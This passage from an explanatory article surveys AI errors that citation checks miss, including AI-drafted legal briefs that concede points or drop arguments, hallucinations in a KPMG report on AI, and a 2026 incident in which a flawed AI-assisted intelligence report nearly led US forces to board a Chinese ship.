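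Other mistakes involve no false citation. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice. Confirming that every citation exists is not enough to show that a brief is sound, since that is the part newer models are least likely to get wrong.

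In the example at the start, every check caught the error. Looking up a citation catches almost every invented case, but it misses many errors where the case is real and the model described it wrongly.

### A consultancy report and a Chinese ship

Organisations with many expert staff also miss errors. Hale (2026) reports in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication about AI by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, contained many AI hallucinations.

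In a more dangerous incident, CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. CNN relied on anonymous sources, four of whom were familiar with the incident. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the report indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to intercept it. According to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026), officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

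Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a commentary strongly opposed to military use of AI, gives more detail from CNN's report. An analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and it combined public shipping data with classified intercepts to reach the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. If this is right, the familiar official format probably made the claim more convincing but gave officers no further evidence for it, much as longer explanations did in the experiments.

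The model's share of the blame is less clear. The Straits Times attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, and Brittiney V to the chatbot. The chatbot's name and exact replies are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the replies expressed any doubt that the finished report left out.
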